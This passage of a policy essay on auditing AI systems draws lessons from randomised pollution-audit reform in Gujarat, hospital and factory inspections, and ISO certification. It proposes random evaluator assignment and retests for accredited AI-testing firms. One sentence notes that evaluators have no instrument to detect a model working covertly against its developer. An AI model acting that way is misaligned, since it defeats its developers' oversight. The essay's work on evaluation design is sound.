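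The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. A plant could pay the auditor on the side for a better report if there were no rechecks, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency without random assignment. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, because the pollution auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But all the auditors in the new system got it at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed.

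Higher pay alone does not explain the results. On average, the pool paid 21,000 rupees more per audit than plants had been paying, but the researchers estimated that taking proper measurements cost an extra 26,000. The higher fee covered most of that extra cost, and the other changes gave auditors a reason to do honest work.

### How far these results carry over to AI

The table compares the main studies with AI evaluation. Only the Gujarat researchers assigned providers to clients at random, so their study is the best evidence that a change in the rules caused a change in quality.

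| Study | Design | Main result | Resemblance to AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lam and colleagues**, hospitals | Comparison of 4,400 hospitals | Readmissions 0.8 points lower with accreditation; no clear difference in deaths | Weak, because hospitals treat patients and evaluators only report |
| **Barnett and colleagues**, hospital inspections | Same hospitals in different weeks | Deaths about 0.1 points lower in inspection weeks | Fair, because evaluators may also work harder when someone is watching |
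| **Levine and Toffel**, ISO 9001 | Nearly 1,000 matched companies | Better survival and growth | Weak, because sales do not measure accuracy |
| **Short and colleagues**, factory inspectors | 16,795 inspections by one company | Violations vary by 4 to 8 per cent with team and payer | Strong, because the work mixes checklists with judgement |
| **Duflo and colleagues**, pollution auditors | Random assignment of 473 plants | False reports of compliance down about 80 per cent | Strong on incentives, weaker on measurement |

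In each case of improvement, someone other than the provider could see the result. Engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own readings, and inspectors were present in the hospitals. Clean air inspectors visited factories with ISO 14001 certificates, and customers of companies with ISO 9001 certificates could return bad products. Responsible Care, whose members at first assessed themselves, produced no such improvement. The idea that outside scrutiny explains the improvements is only a reasonable guess, because the studies are few and very different, and adding outside certifiers to Responsible Care did not clearly help.

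Who chooses the provider may matter even more than who pays. In the factory inspections, having the supplier pay reduced recorded violations by only 8 per cent, but the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, so suppliers had little chance to shop for a lenient inspector. Plants in Gujarat could hire whoever they liked, and false reports were far more common there. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the comparison holds, a developer that pays for its evaluation is less of a problem than one that also picks the evaluator.

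The Gujarat audit experiment differs from AI evaluation in ways that could reduce the benefit of copying it. The engineering colleges that rechecked the auditors' work used the same instruments and procedures, and everyone accepted their readings as close to the truth. A second team can recheck almost as easily whether a chatbot reveals account numbers, but it has no comparable instrument for finding out whether a model is working covertly against its developer. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's water and electricity, and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. A voluntary accreditor has no comparable power to make developers act on an honest report.

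Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. If only two organisations can test a model's knowledge of biology, a developer would have an even chance of getting the one it preferred. More firms test ordinary chatbots. When Singapore's AI Verify Foundation introduces accredited firms to customers, it could ask some customers to accept a firm at random and pay that firm a flat fee from a common pool. A second firm could then retest one chatbot in five. If a retest costs as much as the original test, this would add about a fifth to the total cost of testing. A firm that issued ten false reports would have an 89 per cent chance of a retest on at least one of them, and the paired results would give the foundation its first estimate of how much its members' results differ.
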